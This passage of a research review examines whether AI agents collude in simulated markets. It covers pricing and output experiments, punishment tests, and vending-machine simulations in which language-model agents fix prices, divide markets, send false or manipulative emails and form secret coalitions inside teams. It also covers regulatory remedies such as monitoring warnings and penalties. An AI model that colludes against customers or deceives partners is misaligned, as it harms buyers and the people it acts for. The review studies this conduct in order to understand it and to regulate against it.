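Here m is the weight on money, a is the share of that weight given to the partner, and v is the weight on the environment. The weight e is positive for a model that dislikes inequality and negative for one that seeks it. The method estimated these weights together with habits that could look like preferences, such as ignoring future rounds or repeating the previous choice. Otherwise a model that contributed little because it failed to plan ahead might seem selfish.

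Without special instructions, e was close to zero for all three models in both the simple choices and the dilemmas. In the simple choices, the models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and the partner's, which is a concern for the total rather than for equal shares. In the dilemmas, the partner's share a fell almost to zero.

This difference remained in the final round, when the models had no later rounds to plan for. They earned more for themselves than their simple choices had predicted. Dictator-style choices therefore poorly predict how these models behave in a dilemma. However, weights and habits estimated in one dilemma helped to predict choices in the others.

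A value of e near zero doesn't rule out a preference for being ahead, because the formula uses the same weight whether a model is ahead or behind. A model with that preference would tend to narrow the gap when behind and widen it when ahead, and these effects could cancel out. Estimating α and β separately would reveal this.

The models showed a much clearer preference, for or against equality, when Abels and colleagues gave them personas, which were written descriptions of what to value. The average estimate of e in the dilemmas was 0.98 for a persona that valued only equality (the target was 1) and −0.99 for one that valued only inequality (the target was −1). The models followed milder instructions less precisely, with an average of −0.27 for a target of −0.5.

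The evidence suggests that models respond to wording and assigned role rather than having a stable preference for equal shares. Some models from 2024 and 2025 gave up points to get ahead of a peer or lower a peer's score, but the setting suggested a contest. The three 2026 models gave inequality almost no weight until they were assigned a persona that did. In the dilemmas, they most consistently favored their own payoff. All three are much smaller than the leading commercial models, which may behave differently. However, the newest models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested also changed their decisions when the description changed.

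## Do AI agents that watch their rivals collude?

In most experiments on collusion among AI agents, each seller sees its rivals' prices but not their profits. Prices are enough for a selfish seller to notice and punish a rival's price cut.

### Learning to punish a price cut

Calvano and colleagues built a Bertrand market that many later studies reuse. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to make, and a seller that raises its price loses customers gradually instead of all at once. In the version that *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* describes, the share of buyers who choose seller A is

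exp((2 − a)/0.25) ÷ [exp((2 − a)/0.25) + exp((2 − b)/0.25) + 1]

Here a and b are the two prices, exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the final 1 represents people who buy from neither seller. With 100 potential buyers, the formula gives these profits:

| Situation | A's price | B's price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
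| Joint-profit maximum | 1.93 | 1.93 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A undercuts | 1.66 | 1.93 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

Seller A gains 7.5 in the round when it undercuts. If both sellers then charge the Nash price for one round, A loses 11.4 compared with full collusion. Even a brief punishment can therefore deter a seller that gives enough weight to the next round.

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs started with none of this programmed in. Each program's table defined situations by the previous round's prices, so the program could learn one reply to a rival that had kept its price up and another to a rival that had undercut it. The programs tried random prices less and less often as training went on, and they ended with prices above the Nash level. To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a round, and its rival responded by cutting its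 own price.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated this test with newly trained programs, which had a profit-based collusion index of 0.86. One round after the forced cut, the rival lowered its own price by 1.3 times the size of that cut. The program that was forced to cut earned less profit than if it had left its price alone.

Other learning algorithms compete harder. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven of them in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller wins every buyer. After 10 million rounds, prices were close to cost in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve an algorithm called UCB, but two UCB sellers kept prices near the highest level allowed. UCB learns only from its own profits and ignores rivals' prices, so the two sellers kept prices high without the reward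 and punishment that Calvano and colleagues require before they call an outcome collusion.

### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues had language models set prices in Calvano and colleagues' market. They first tested several models as the only seller and chose GPT-4, released in 2023, because it priced well. Two copies competed for 300 rounds. Before setting each price, an agent received its own cost, a price ceiling, the plans it had written in the previous round, and a record of up to 100 past rounds with both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. It did not see the demand formula or its rival's profit, and it could not send messages.

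Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both told the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and encouraged it to explore different prices. The cautious prompt also told it not to do anything that undermines profitability. The exploratory prompt suggested trying risky or aggressive prices to gather data, and said that a seller usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor. Neither prompt mentioned coordination or retaliation.

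Over the last 50 rounds of 21 runs per prompt, prices were above the Nash level with both prompts. They were much higher with the cautious one, and some exceeded the monopoly price. Agents with the cautious prompt also wrote more often about avoiding a price war. To test whether such writing affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with text about avoiding a price war, and ran the market again from that point. Prices rose, so the agent's written concern about retaliation was partly responsible for the high prices, although this does not establish that the rival would have retaliated.

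The prompt's wording had a similar effect on another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, but prices were lower. With the cautious prompt, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* reports prices above the Nash level in 76 percent of runs and above the monopoly level in about 5 percent. With the exploratory prompt, prices were above the Nash level in only 29 percent of runs, and the average price was below that level.

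### Agreements, matched prices and divided markets

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents acted as sellers. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent had written that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents used the public board to match one another's prices to the penny.

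The messages are direct evidence of explicit collusion, because the agents wrote down what they were agreeing to. The matched prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with identical goods and costs would also charge identical prices if they competed as hard as possible. The markup over the wholesale price matters more, but Anthropic's account does not give it.

Anthropic links the result to the agents' similarity, since copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

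Bichler and colleagues studied language-model sellers that could not communicate, in a market where the cheaper seller wins every buyer. They compared two kinds of agent. A full-record agent set a price every round after reading both sellers' past prices. A summary agent saw only a summary of its own results, and every 25 or 50 rounds it chose a set of probabilities that software used to draw its prices. The two kinds of agent also received different prompts.

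Two full-record agents kept prices so high that buyers received only 15 percent of the total gains from trade, compared with 95 percent with two summary agents. The section on showing and hiding outcomes addresses how much of this difference comes from seeing the rival's price.

The agents' written plans suggest why full-record agents held back from undercutting even though a small price cut would have won the whole market. Ninety-four percent of the full-record agents' plans mentioned matters such as avoiding a price war or restoring high prices after a slump, compared with 34 percent of the summary agents' plans. In one run, a full-record agent faced a simple program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without sales. From the third round, the agent matched the program's price. Each tie gave both of them sales, so the program kept raising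 its price and the agent followed. They reached the price ceiling in round 21 and stayed there, even though the program was incapable of agreeing to anything.

Larger groups did not always compete harder. In another single run, four full-record agents failed several times to raise prices, then kept them at the ceiling from round 74 onwards. With three such agents, prices kept falling and recovering. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, and warn that an agent might have profited from a one-round price cut even when high prices looked stable.

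Sellers can also collude by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used a Cournot market with two sellers and two goods, following an experiment by Lin and colleagues. Suppose one seller can make the first good for 40 per unit and the second for 50, while its rival can make the first for 50 and the second for 40. The price of each good is 100 minus half the total output of that good.

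| Each seller makes | Price of each good | Each seller earns |
|---|---|---|
| 46.7 units of its cheaper good, 26.7 of the other (Nash equilibrium) | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| 60 units of its cheaper good only (full division) | 70 | 1,800 |
| 80 units of its cheaper good, 5 of the other | 57.5 | 1,438 |

The agents saw past quantities, prices, market shares and profits, though perhaps only their own profits. Without rules against collusion, half of the 90 runs ended in what Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues class as severe collusion. They base this rating on how much each seller specialises and how concentrated the output of each good is, compared with the Nash equilibrium.

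The rating is hard to interpret because it does not include prices. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, Lin's agents often settled near 80 units of one good and 5 of the other, as in the last row of the table. That division of the market would be rated severe, even though buyers would pay less and sellers would earn slightly less than at the Nash equilibrium.

### A simulated year of vending machines

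Agents in the markets above choose only one or two numbers per round. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined agents with much more freedom. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation that Andon Labs maintains, several language-model agents, usually four, each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays $2 a day, buys stock from suppliers and sets its own prices. The simulation scores each agent separately on its profit.

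Agents can see rivals' prices and stock levels. A seller that regularly checks a rival's stock could estimate the rival's sales and revenue, but not its profit, because the seller can't see what the rival paid for its goods. Agents can also send one another money, products and private emails. They are instructed to run the business profitably, and the instructions neither encourage nor forbid collusion or deception.

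Li and colleagues used a language model and automatic checks against the simulation's records to classify 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 models. They labeled 12.6 percent of the emails misaligned, meaning they contained a threat, manipulation, a false claim or an attempt to collude against customers. About 65 percent of the misaligned emails were false claims, and about 21 percent, or less than 3 percent of all emails, concerned collusion.

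Some proposals were very specific. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, wrote to Gemini 3 Pro suggesting $2.50 for standard snacks and $3.00 for water, and said that other operators had been discussing the same idea. The count excludes joint orders from suppliers, which need not harm customers, and cases where a seller matched a rival's price without sending a message.

An email counts as collusion if it proposes to fix prices, whether or not anyone follows through, so the figures measure how often agents tried to collude, not how long any cartel lasted. Agents kept 57 percent of the promises to transfer money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 32 percent of those in neutral emails. These percentages don't show how often agents kept to agreed prices.

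An agent's odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if one of the last five emails from the same partner had been misaligned. The agents may have been retaliating, but some of these exchanges could be one agent proposing a price and another accepting it.

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School also studied agents running simulated vending machines (Harvard Gazette, 2026). Soltes says that decisions to collude on prices or withhold refunds were "deliberately done by agents to maximize profitability." Li and colleagues report that the Harvard researchers drew their examples from the same set of simulations, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

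Li and colleagues are also more cautious about intent. They had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 218 misaligned emails, and only 33 of the summaries explicitly confirmed a misaligned aim. Most of those 33 involved collusion, which supports Soltes's claims about price-fixing more than those about misconduct in general.

| Study | Models | What agents saw of rivals | Communication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
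| Calvano and colleagues | Q-learning programs | Prices | None | Prices above Nash; rivals punished a forced cut |
| Fish and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4 | Prices | None | Prices above Nash with both prompts |
| *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Prices | None | Average price above Nash with one prompt, below it with the other |
| Anthropic | Claude models | Prices | Private channel in one version | Price floors by round 3; identical prices without the channel |
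| Bichler and colleagues | Several, including Gemini 3 Flash | Prices (full-record agents); nothing (summary agents) | None | High prices between full-record agents, low prices between summary agents |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Quantities, prices and market shares; perhaps profits | None | Severe market division in half of runs |
| Li and colleagues | 13 language models | Prices and stock | Private email | Collusion in under 3 percent of emails |
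| Soltes and Jung, in the Harvard Gazette | From the same simulations | Prices and stock | Private email | Examples of agents choosing to collude |

### Collusion or bad pricing?

Tran and Yu give an extreme example of a seller that overcharges by mistake. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, charged far more than the monopoly price, earned only 13 percent of the Nash profit, and ignored its rival. Tran and Yu then multiplied all amounts of money by ten in seven set-ups with other models. This should make no difference to a seller that understands the market, but the price index changed in six of the seven.

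To separate mistakes from collusion, Tran and Yu test whether a price cut would provoke punishment:

1. They copy a running market, including each agent's history and notes and the random numbers that will affect its later choices.
2. In one copy, they force a seller to cut its price for one round.
3. They let both copies continue and compare the rival's prices.
4. They compare the rival's response with that of a seller that wants only the highest profit in the current round.

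For example, suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63 in one copy. If the rival also charges 1.63 in that copy but stays at 1.81 in the other, it has matched the cut in full. The fourth step is necessary because even a seller that isn't punishing its rival lowers its price somewhat when the rival does. In this market, it lowers its price by about 0.3 to 0.4 for each unit the rival cuts.

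Of nine language models given only a prompt, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts. It matched a 10 percent cut almost exactly, while a seller interested only in current profit would have matched only about 37 percent of it. But GPT-5.2's profit over eight runs averaged 1.14 times the Nash profit, which is not a significant increase. Full collusion would have earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit. Prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of the eight runs.

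The test also casts doubt on evidence that Fish and colleagues drew from ordinary play. They had found that an agent tended to charge less after its rival had charged less, and took this as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model that had no reason to punish, because they had told it to consider only the current round. What agents write can also mislead, since several open-weight models wrote about price wars or retaliation but none retaliated when a rival cut its price.

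Two pairs of agents can earn the same high profits for different reasons. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B by reinforcement learning against several kinds of rivals and then paired each trained model with a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | Profit against a copy | Copy's response to a 10% cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Close to Nash | None | No clear gain or loss |
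| One that always copied its last price | 1.50 times Nash | None | Yes |
| One that often undercut it | 1.49 times Nash | Matched it in full | No |

The model that trained against a price-copying rival learned not to cut its own price, but it had no chance to learn how to respond to a cut because that rival never cut first. Two copies of this model therefore kept prices high, although either could have gained by undercutting. The model that trained against an undercutting rival learned to match cuts, and its copies kept each other's prices up. Buyers would see the same prices in both markets, but only the copies that match cuts are colluding in Calvano and colleagues' sense. This enforcement was fragile, since it appeared in four of nine training runs and cuts of 5 percent or less were still profitable.

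Defenders of the collusion findings can reply that buyers pay too much whether or not anyone would punish a price cut. Bad pricing also cannot explain all of the findings, because GPT-4 had priced well as a lone seller, and planting worries about a price war changed its prices. Anthropic's agents agreed on price floors in writing, so the evidence of their agreement does not depend on interpreting their prices.

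Tran and Yu's audit did not test GPT-4 or the leading models from companies other than OpenAI, and a price cut that lasts one round would not reveal an agent that punishes only repeated cheating. Still, their results change what the price experiments can establish. Language-model sellers can clearly reach high prices without communicating, and some readily fix prices when they can talk, but there is much less evidence that they usually keep prices high by threatening to punish one another.

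### Coalitions inside a team

Agents that are supposed to share a goal can also collude in ways that harm their own team. *Colosseum* (Nakamura et al., 2026) tests for this by giving a group of language-model agents a joint task and measuring regret, which is how far the group's result falls short of the best one possible. If a team could score 100 but scores 80 because two members favor each other, its regret is 20. Most of the models tested showed some tendency to collude when a few members had a secret channel. However, agents often planned to collude in their messages and then chose actions that did little harm to the joint task, so their messages, like those of the sellers that wrote about price wars, did not reliably predict their actions.

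### Warnings, penalties and public rules

If high prices come from mistakes, catching secret agreements will not lower them, but changing what sellers earn might. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* compares three remedies in Fish and colleagues' market, using DeepSeek-V3.1. Each figure in the table is the price-based collusion index averaged over seven runs.

| Remedy | Cautious prompt | Exploratory prompt |
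|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Deductions from profit for high prices | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

With the cautious prompt, the warning lowered the index by 0.33. Switching to the exploratory prompt without adding the warning lowered it by 0.74. The wording of the goal a seller's owner sets may therefore matter more than a warning.

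The deductions worked better. Software estimated the probability that a regulator would notice the prices, multiplied it by the seller's accumulated overcharges, and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. The agents did not know the rule and saw only their reduced profits. Their plans contained no clear sign that they suspected a regulator, so they probably lowered prices because high ones had become less profitable. By the end of the runs with the cautious prompt, the deductions averaged less than 5 percent of profit.

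The third seller had the largest effect, although it set its prices at random around the old Nash price and did not try to undercut the others. Adding it also lowered the Nash price from about 1.47 to 1.38, and the figures in the last row use this lower benchmark. Part of the effect is ordinary competition from an extra seller, and a regulator cannot easily add a seller to a real market.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a written ban and enforced rules in their Cournot market, with 90 runs for each. The ban, a set of principles against collusion in each agent's prompt, did not reliably improve outcomes. Under the enforced rules, software checked the public record of quantities, prices and market shares for signs of market division. It could warn a seller, then fine it, then suspend it. Sellers could regain good standing by changing their behavior. Every round, each agent received a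 notice of its status and the possible penalties.

These rules reduced the share of runs with severe collusion from 50 percent to 5.6 percent. On a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), the average rating fell from 3.1 to 1.8.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect rules like these to deter even completely selfish sellers if the chance of a penalty times its cost at least equals the gain from colluding. In the example above, full division raises each seller's profit by about 356 per round. If the software detects this half the time, the penalty must cost the seller at least 711 per round of collusion.

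But a better rating does not necessarily mean lower prices, because the rating measures how sellers divide production. If two sellers that each made 80 units of one good and 5 of the other moved to the Nash equilibrium, their rating would improve from "severe" to "no evidence of collusion", but the price of each good would rise from 57.5 to 63.3.

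## How are the gains from collusion divided?

Two sellers with the same costs can earn equal profits by settling on the same output or price. Sellers with different costs must also settle how to divide the profit. Suppose the price is 91 minus total output, and each unit costs 13 for seller L and 25 for seller H. As a monopolist, L would want a price of 52 and H a price of 58, so they disagree even about the price. Their total profit is largest, at 1,521, when L makes 39 units and H makes none. H would accept that only if L paid it, and sellers that cannot communicate have no obvious way to arrange a payment.

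### Learning sellers with unequal costs

Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025), in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, had pairs of Q-learning programs play this Cournot market. The researchers tested seven pairs of costs, ranging from 19 for both sellers to 1 for one and 37 for the other. Each round, a program chose one of 16 outputs between 0 and 45 units after seeing how much each seller had produced in the previous round. It learned from its own profit and never saw its rival's profit or costs. Martin and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each pair of costs and averaged the results.

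Total output was about 40 units, compared with 48 at the Nash equilibrium. When their costs were equal, the sellers together earned about 1,275, a collusion index of 0.85. Programs that could not remember past outputs stayed close to the Nash equilibrium, so keeping output low depended on being able to react to a rival. In more than 60 percent of simulations with memory, neither seller could have gained by deviating for one round.

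Martin and colleagues compared these results with several rules for dividing profits and concluded that equal relative gains fitted best. Under this rule, which they take from Roth and Malouf, each seller earns the same multiple of its fallback profit, the amount it would earn if cooperation broke down:

L's profit ÷ L's fallback profit = H's profit ÷ H's fallback profit

The rule also assumes that neither seller could earn more without the other earning less.

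With costs of 13 and 25, L earns 900 and H earns 324 at the Nash equilibrium. If these are the fallback profits, the firms can both multiply them by at most about 1.117. L then makes 24.2 units and H makes 12.3, the price is 54.5, and they earn 1,006 and 362. Each firm's profit rises by about 12 percent, which is 106 for L and 38 for H.

Martin and colleagues also tried a harsher fallback, the most a seller can earn when its rival floods the market with 45 units. This fallback is 272 for L and 110 for H. The largest possible multiple is then about 3.54, which gives L 965 and H 391. The table compares these results with other divisions of profit.

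| Division | L earns | H earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 900 | 324 |
| Joint-profit maximum | 1,521 | 0 |
| Equal profits | 630 | 630 |
| Equal relative gains, Nash fallback | 1,006 | 362 |
| Equal relative gains, harsher fallback | 965 | 391 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, Nash fallback | 958 | 396 |
| Equal gains over Nash | 966 | 390 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves each seller the same fraction of the way from its fallback profit to what it would earn as a monopolist.

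Across the seven pairs of costs, the typical error in predicting total profit was about 26 for equal relative gains with the harsher fallback, 29 for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and 382 for equal profits. In a second set of simulations, in which only H's cost varied, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule was more accurate than equal relative gains, with an error of 18 compared with 40.

These errors concern the sellers' total profit. For how the sellers divided it, Martin and colleagues rely on a graph in which each seller's average profit is close to the prediction of equal relative gains. The graph is good evidence against equal profits, but it doesn't clearly show which rule the sellers' division follows. In the example above, three rules give L between 958 and 966, including equal gains over Nash, which Martin and colleagues did not test.

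### Is a concern for fairness necessary?

These programs are rewarded only for their own profit, so the division cannot reflect a concern for fairness. The threat that collusion will break down can explain much of it. If a breakdown means a return to the Nash equilibrium, L has no reason to accept less than 900, and H has no reason to accept less than 324. Within these limits, among divisions that waste no profit, L can earn between 900 and about 1,059, while H earns between 324 and about 437. Equal profits of 630 are outside this range because L would earn more without cooperating. A low-cost seller receives more because it has less to lose from a breakdown.

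Self-interest does not determine where in that range the sellers settle. Averaging may also make the results look more moderate than the individual simulations were. If L did very well in half of them and H did very well in the other half, the average would resemble a compromise that no pair of programs had reached.

One seller may have lost from colluding when costs were 1 and 37, although Martin and colleagues report that both sellers earned well above their Nash profits at every level of inequality. Total profit at those costs was about 1,800, the same as at the Nash equilibrium, so any gain for one seller must have come at roughly the other's expense. Equal relative gains with the harsher fallback predicts a small transfer of this kind, with L's profit falling from 1,764 at the Nash equilibrium to 1,751 and H's rising from 36 to 70.

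The division can also depend on the market and on who is playing. Martin and colleagues note that when Calvano and colleagues gave their price-setting programs unequal costs, the high-cost seller gained relatively more. They also cite an experiment by Fischer and Normann in which people with unequal costs colluded only when they could communicate, and the high-cost seller again had a relative advantage.

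### Dividing a market by product

Sellers can avoid negotiating over shares of one product if each takes a different product. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, created the two-product market that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues later used, where each seller has a cost advantage in a different product. The agents saw prices and their own market shares and profits, but not their rival's profit.

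According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the first version of the study used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and the agents divided the market in all ten runs in which the two sellers' costs mirrored each other. These costs made it obvious which product each seller should take. They also meant that a full division gave both sellers the same profit, so equal profits are not evidence that either seller aimed for equality.

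A seller could still gain in the short run by breaking the arrangement. In the full division described earlier, each seller makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. If one seller also makes 20 units of its rival's product, it earns another 200 that round and costs its rival 600. In a run with GPT-4.1, neither seller returned to a product it had left, which Lin and colleagues took as a sign that both expected retaliation. They did not test this by forcing a seller to return. Not every agent treated the division as permanent. In another run, a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent considered returning to a product after its rival reduced output.

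Later work suggests that market division is common but doesn't always harm buyers. In a revised version of the study, Lin and colleagues tested six newer models. Many divided the market, but only a few reduced output enough to leave buyers worse off than at the Nash equilibrium. The severe division that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues later found may not have harmed buyers either.

### Large sellers that hold back

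When sellers differ in size, the larger ones may account for most of the output restriction that keeps prices high. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), five GPT-4 agents ran firms with 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent of a market. Each agent saw total output, the price and its own results, so it could not tell which rivals were restricting output.

In all three runs, the four larger firms produced less than their Nash output and the smallest produced more. Average prices were 12 to 32 percent above the Nash level. Every firm earned at least its Nash profit, and the smallest earned more than twice its Nash profit.

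The smallest firm could benefit without taking part in any scheme. Its extra output barely lowered the price, so expanding was profitable as long as the others limited theirs. A large firm that expanded would have lowered the price on a much greater volume of its own sales.

Deshpande and Jacobson interpret the larger firms' restraint as tacit collusion. In simpler markets, GPT-4 had found the Nash output when it played against programs that did not collude, so it is less likely that the larger firms held back because they couldn't find it. However, Deshpande and Jacobson did not test whether the large firms would punish a rival that expanded. When they replaced the two largest firms with programs that always chose the most profitable response to the previous round, prices fell almost to the Nash level and the smallest firm no longer produced far above its Nash output.

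### Markets with several language models

Even sellers with identical costs can divide profits unequally if they run different models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested inexpensive models from four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods in a larger version of Calvano and colleagues' market. Lee compared eleven mixes of sellers, running each mix 20 times. In four mixes, all the sellers used the same model. In six, two sellers used one model and two used another, and in the last, each seller used a different model.

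The agents could not communicate. They saw all four sellers' prices for the last 20 periods but only their own sales and profit. They did not know the demand formula, so when a rival charged less, they could not work out how much it earned.

In markets with only one model, the average collusion index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's index was low because its sellers priced too high, not because they competed. Their average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, so many buyers bought nothing and the sellers lost profit.

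The next table shows the markets with two models. Each model's own index is the collusion index calculated from its sellers' profits alone.

| First and second model | Index for the whole market | Average prices | Each model's own index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.09, 2.07 | 0.88, 0.95 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.85, 1.79 | 0.59, 0.87 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.59, 1.53 | 0.27, 0.39 |
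| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.05, 2.07 | 0.52, 0.17 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.50, 1.60 | 0.25, −0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.63, 1.47 | −0.48, 0.26 |

Gemini did the most to keep prices high. It opened every run at 3.00, while Claude opened at 2.50. Both lowered their prices over the first 30 periods and then rarely changed them. DeepSeek kept adjusting its price and often ended slightly below its rivals. GPT never settled on a price, and only 11 of the 100 runs that included it reached stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

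In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, DeepSeek charged 0.06 less than Gemini and earned about 22 percent more profit. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm maintains a high price and its followers gain sales by charging slightly less. Gemini also benefited from the high prices, earning much more than it would have at the Nash equilibrium.

Gemini's restraint is poor evidence of generosity. At the average prices in that market, a Gemini seller that matched DeepSeek's price would have earned about 12 percent more that round if the others had not reacted. But after period 30, Gemini sellers cut their prices in response to only 22 percent of new undercuts. They may have been avoiding a price war or simply stopped adjusting. An envious seller would have had a further reason to cut its price, but Gemini could not see that DeepSeek was earning more.

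Gemini and Claude shared the gains equally in 14 of 20 runs, and Claude earned more in the other six. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Lee reports the same order for the market in which all four models competed, but Claude's index was slightly higher than DeepSeek's there (0.16 versus 0.12).

The evidence that mixing models changes the overall level of collusion is weaker. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee also reports that in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, models from different developers divided the market about as much as identical models did. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that groups of sellers using different models were not always less prone to collusion. Larger differences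 between agents may have more effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairing Q-learning programs with language-model agents prevented sustained collusion.

Differences between models also affect ordinary bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' belongings. Claude Opus 4.5 earned $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants rated the deals as equally fair whichever model represented them, and Anthropic concluded that those with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage.

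### What the sellers could see

| Sellers | What they saw of rivals | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs with unequal costs | The rival's last output | Both in most cases, with more profit for the low-cost seller |
| Lin and colleagues' agents | Prices and their own market share, which reveal the rival's output | Both equally under a full division, because their costs mirrored each other |
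| Deshpande and Jacobson's agents | Total output | The smallest firm gained most relative to its Nash profit |
| Lee's agents | Every rival's price | Gemini and Claude usually equally; DeepSeek more than Gemini |

None of these sellers saw a rival's profit. The gains from collusion were most equal when sellers had the same or mirrored costs and behaved alike, so they could reach equal profits without comparing earnings. A seller gave up more than its rival when it restricted output or kept its price up while the rival expanded or undercut it. The seller that held back saw only prices or total output, so it could not tell how much more its rival had gained.

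## Does showing or hiding outcomes change what AI agents do?

To test whether it matters what agents can see of one another, an experimenter has to change only what they see. Many comparisons change other things too. In Bichler and colleagues' study, the full-record agents, which saw their rival's prices, charged far more than the summary agents, which did not see them. But the two kinds of agent also received different prompts and made decisions at different intervals, so the comparison cannot show how much of the price difference came from seeing the rival's prices.

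### Every rival's action or only the total

Yao and colleagues varied visibility more directly, using agents that ran on Google's Gemini Pro in a Cournot market and a game of bidding for shares of a resource. When the agents knew how many rivals they had and saw what each one did, they learned to cooperate. When they saw only the total, they behaved somewhat erratically and did not reach cooperative outcomes, though Yao and colleagues give no figures for this condition.

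A seller that wants only the highest profit needs to know only its rivals' total output. If the price is 15 minus the output of all sellers, its best output is half the difference between 15 and its rivals' total. Yao and colleagues conclude that the agents have a built-in notion of fairness and are not entirely rational.

That conclusion goes too far, because the total-only condition also hid the number of rivals. An agent can choose its selfish best reply from the total alone, but it needs the number of rivals to work out its share of a joint plan. In this market, the sellers together earn most when they make 7.5 units in total, which is 2.5 each for three sellers and 1.5 each for five. The agents noted in their written reasoning that they could not reliably estimate joint payoffs without knowing how many rivals there were. Telling them the number but still showing only the total would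 separate the two explanations.

The cooperation also depended on the prompt. Agents told to maximise profit in the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximise profit over all rounds, they changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where they had started. They cooperated when the prompt explained how lower bids would benefit everyone, set low bids as the goal, and recommended matching low bids and punishing high ones. Seeing individual actions let the agents carry out a strategy that the prompt had suggested.

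In one run of the resource game, two agents each bid 0.5 and earned 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium. One then cut its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2. The lower bidder earned about 0.57, and the other earned 1.13 if both valued the resource equally. Despite the gap, the lower bidder kept its bid at 0.1, reasoning that it was earning more than before and that its rival might match the bid, which would equalise their profits. Judging by that round alone, an agent with an envy weight (α) above about 0.12 would have preferred the earlier equal outcome.

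### What the fitted weights mean

Yao and colleagues summarised the agents' behavior with this formula:

V = own payoff + θ × rivals' estimated payoffs − (γ/2) × sum of squared gaps between own action and each rival's action

The weight θ measures concern for rivals' payoffs, and γ measures a preference for parity, meaning equal actions rather than equal payoffs. The agents never saw their rivals' payoffs and estimated them by assuming that rivals were like themselves.

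In the two-seller market, both agents started at the Nash output of 5 units each. In round 2, A cut its output to 4 while B stayed at 5, giving A a θ of 0.4. B then cut its output too, and by round 5 each agent made 3.75 units, the output that maximizes joint profit. Each then had a θ of 1, meaning it acted as if it valued the other's profit as much as its own.

Yao and colleagues then forced B to expand to 5.625 units. A replied with 5, which they interpret as a θ of 0 and a γ of 1. When they forced B down to 2.5, A returned to 3.75. In round 9, near the end of a game, θ fell to 0.6, and in the final round both weights were zero.

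These numbers don't show why the agents acted as they did. Any two sellers at the joint-profit maximum get a θ of 1, including selfish ones that fear retaliation. A replied with 5 units, the Nash output, but a selfish seller would also return to that output to punish a cheat. A single choice also can't determine both θ and γ. If we assume that γ is zero, rather than θ, the same reply implies a θ of −0.11, which is slight hostility. The final round is more informative because concern for a rival should persist even when punishment is no longer possible, and here it did not.

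Parity also disappeared when the agents differed enough in how much each gained per unit. They still acted alike when the difference was small, but beyond some point they suddenly switched to selfish best replies. Yao and colleagues model this as a limit on how much profit an agent will give up to match its rival, but they do not report how large the difference was when the agents switched.

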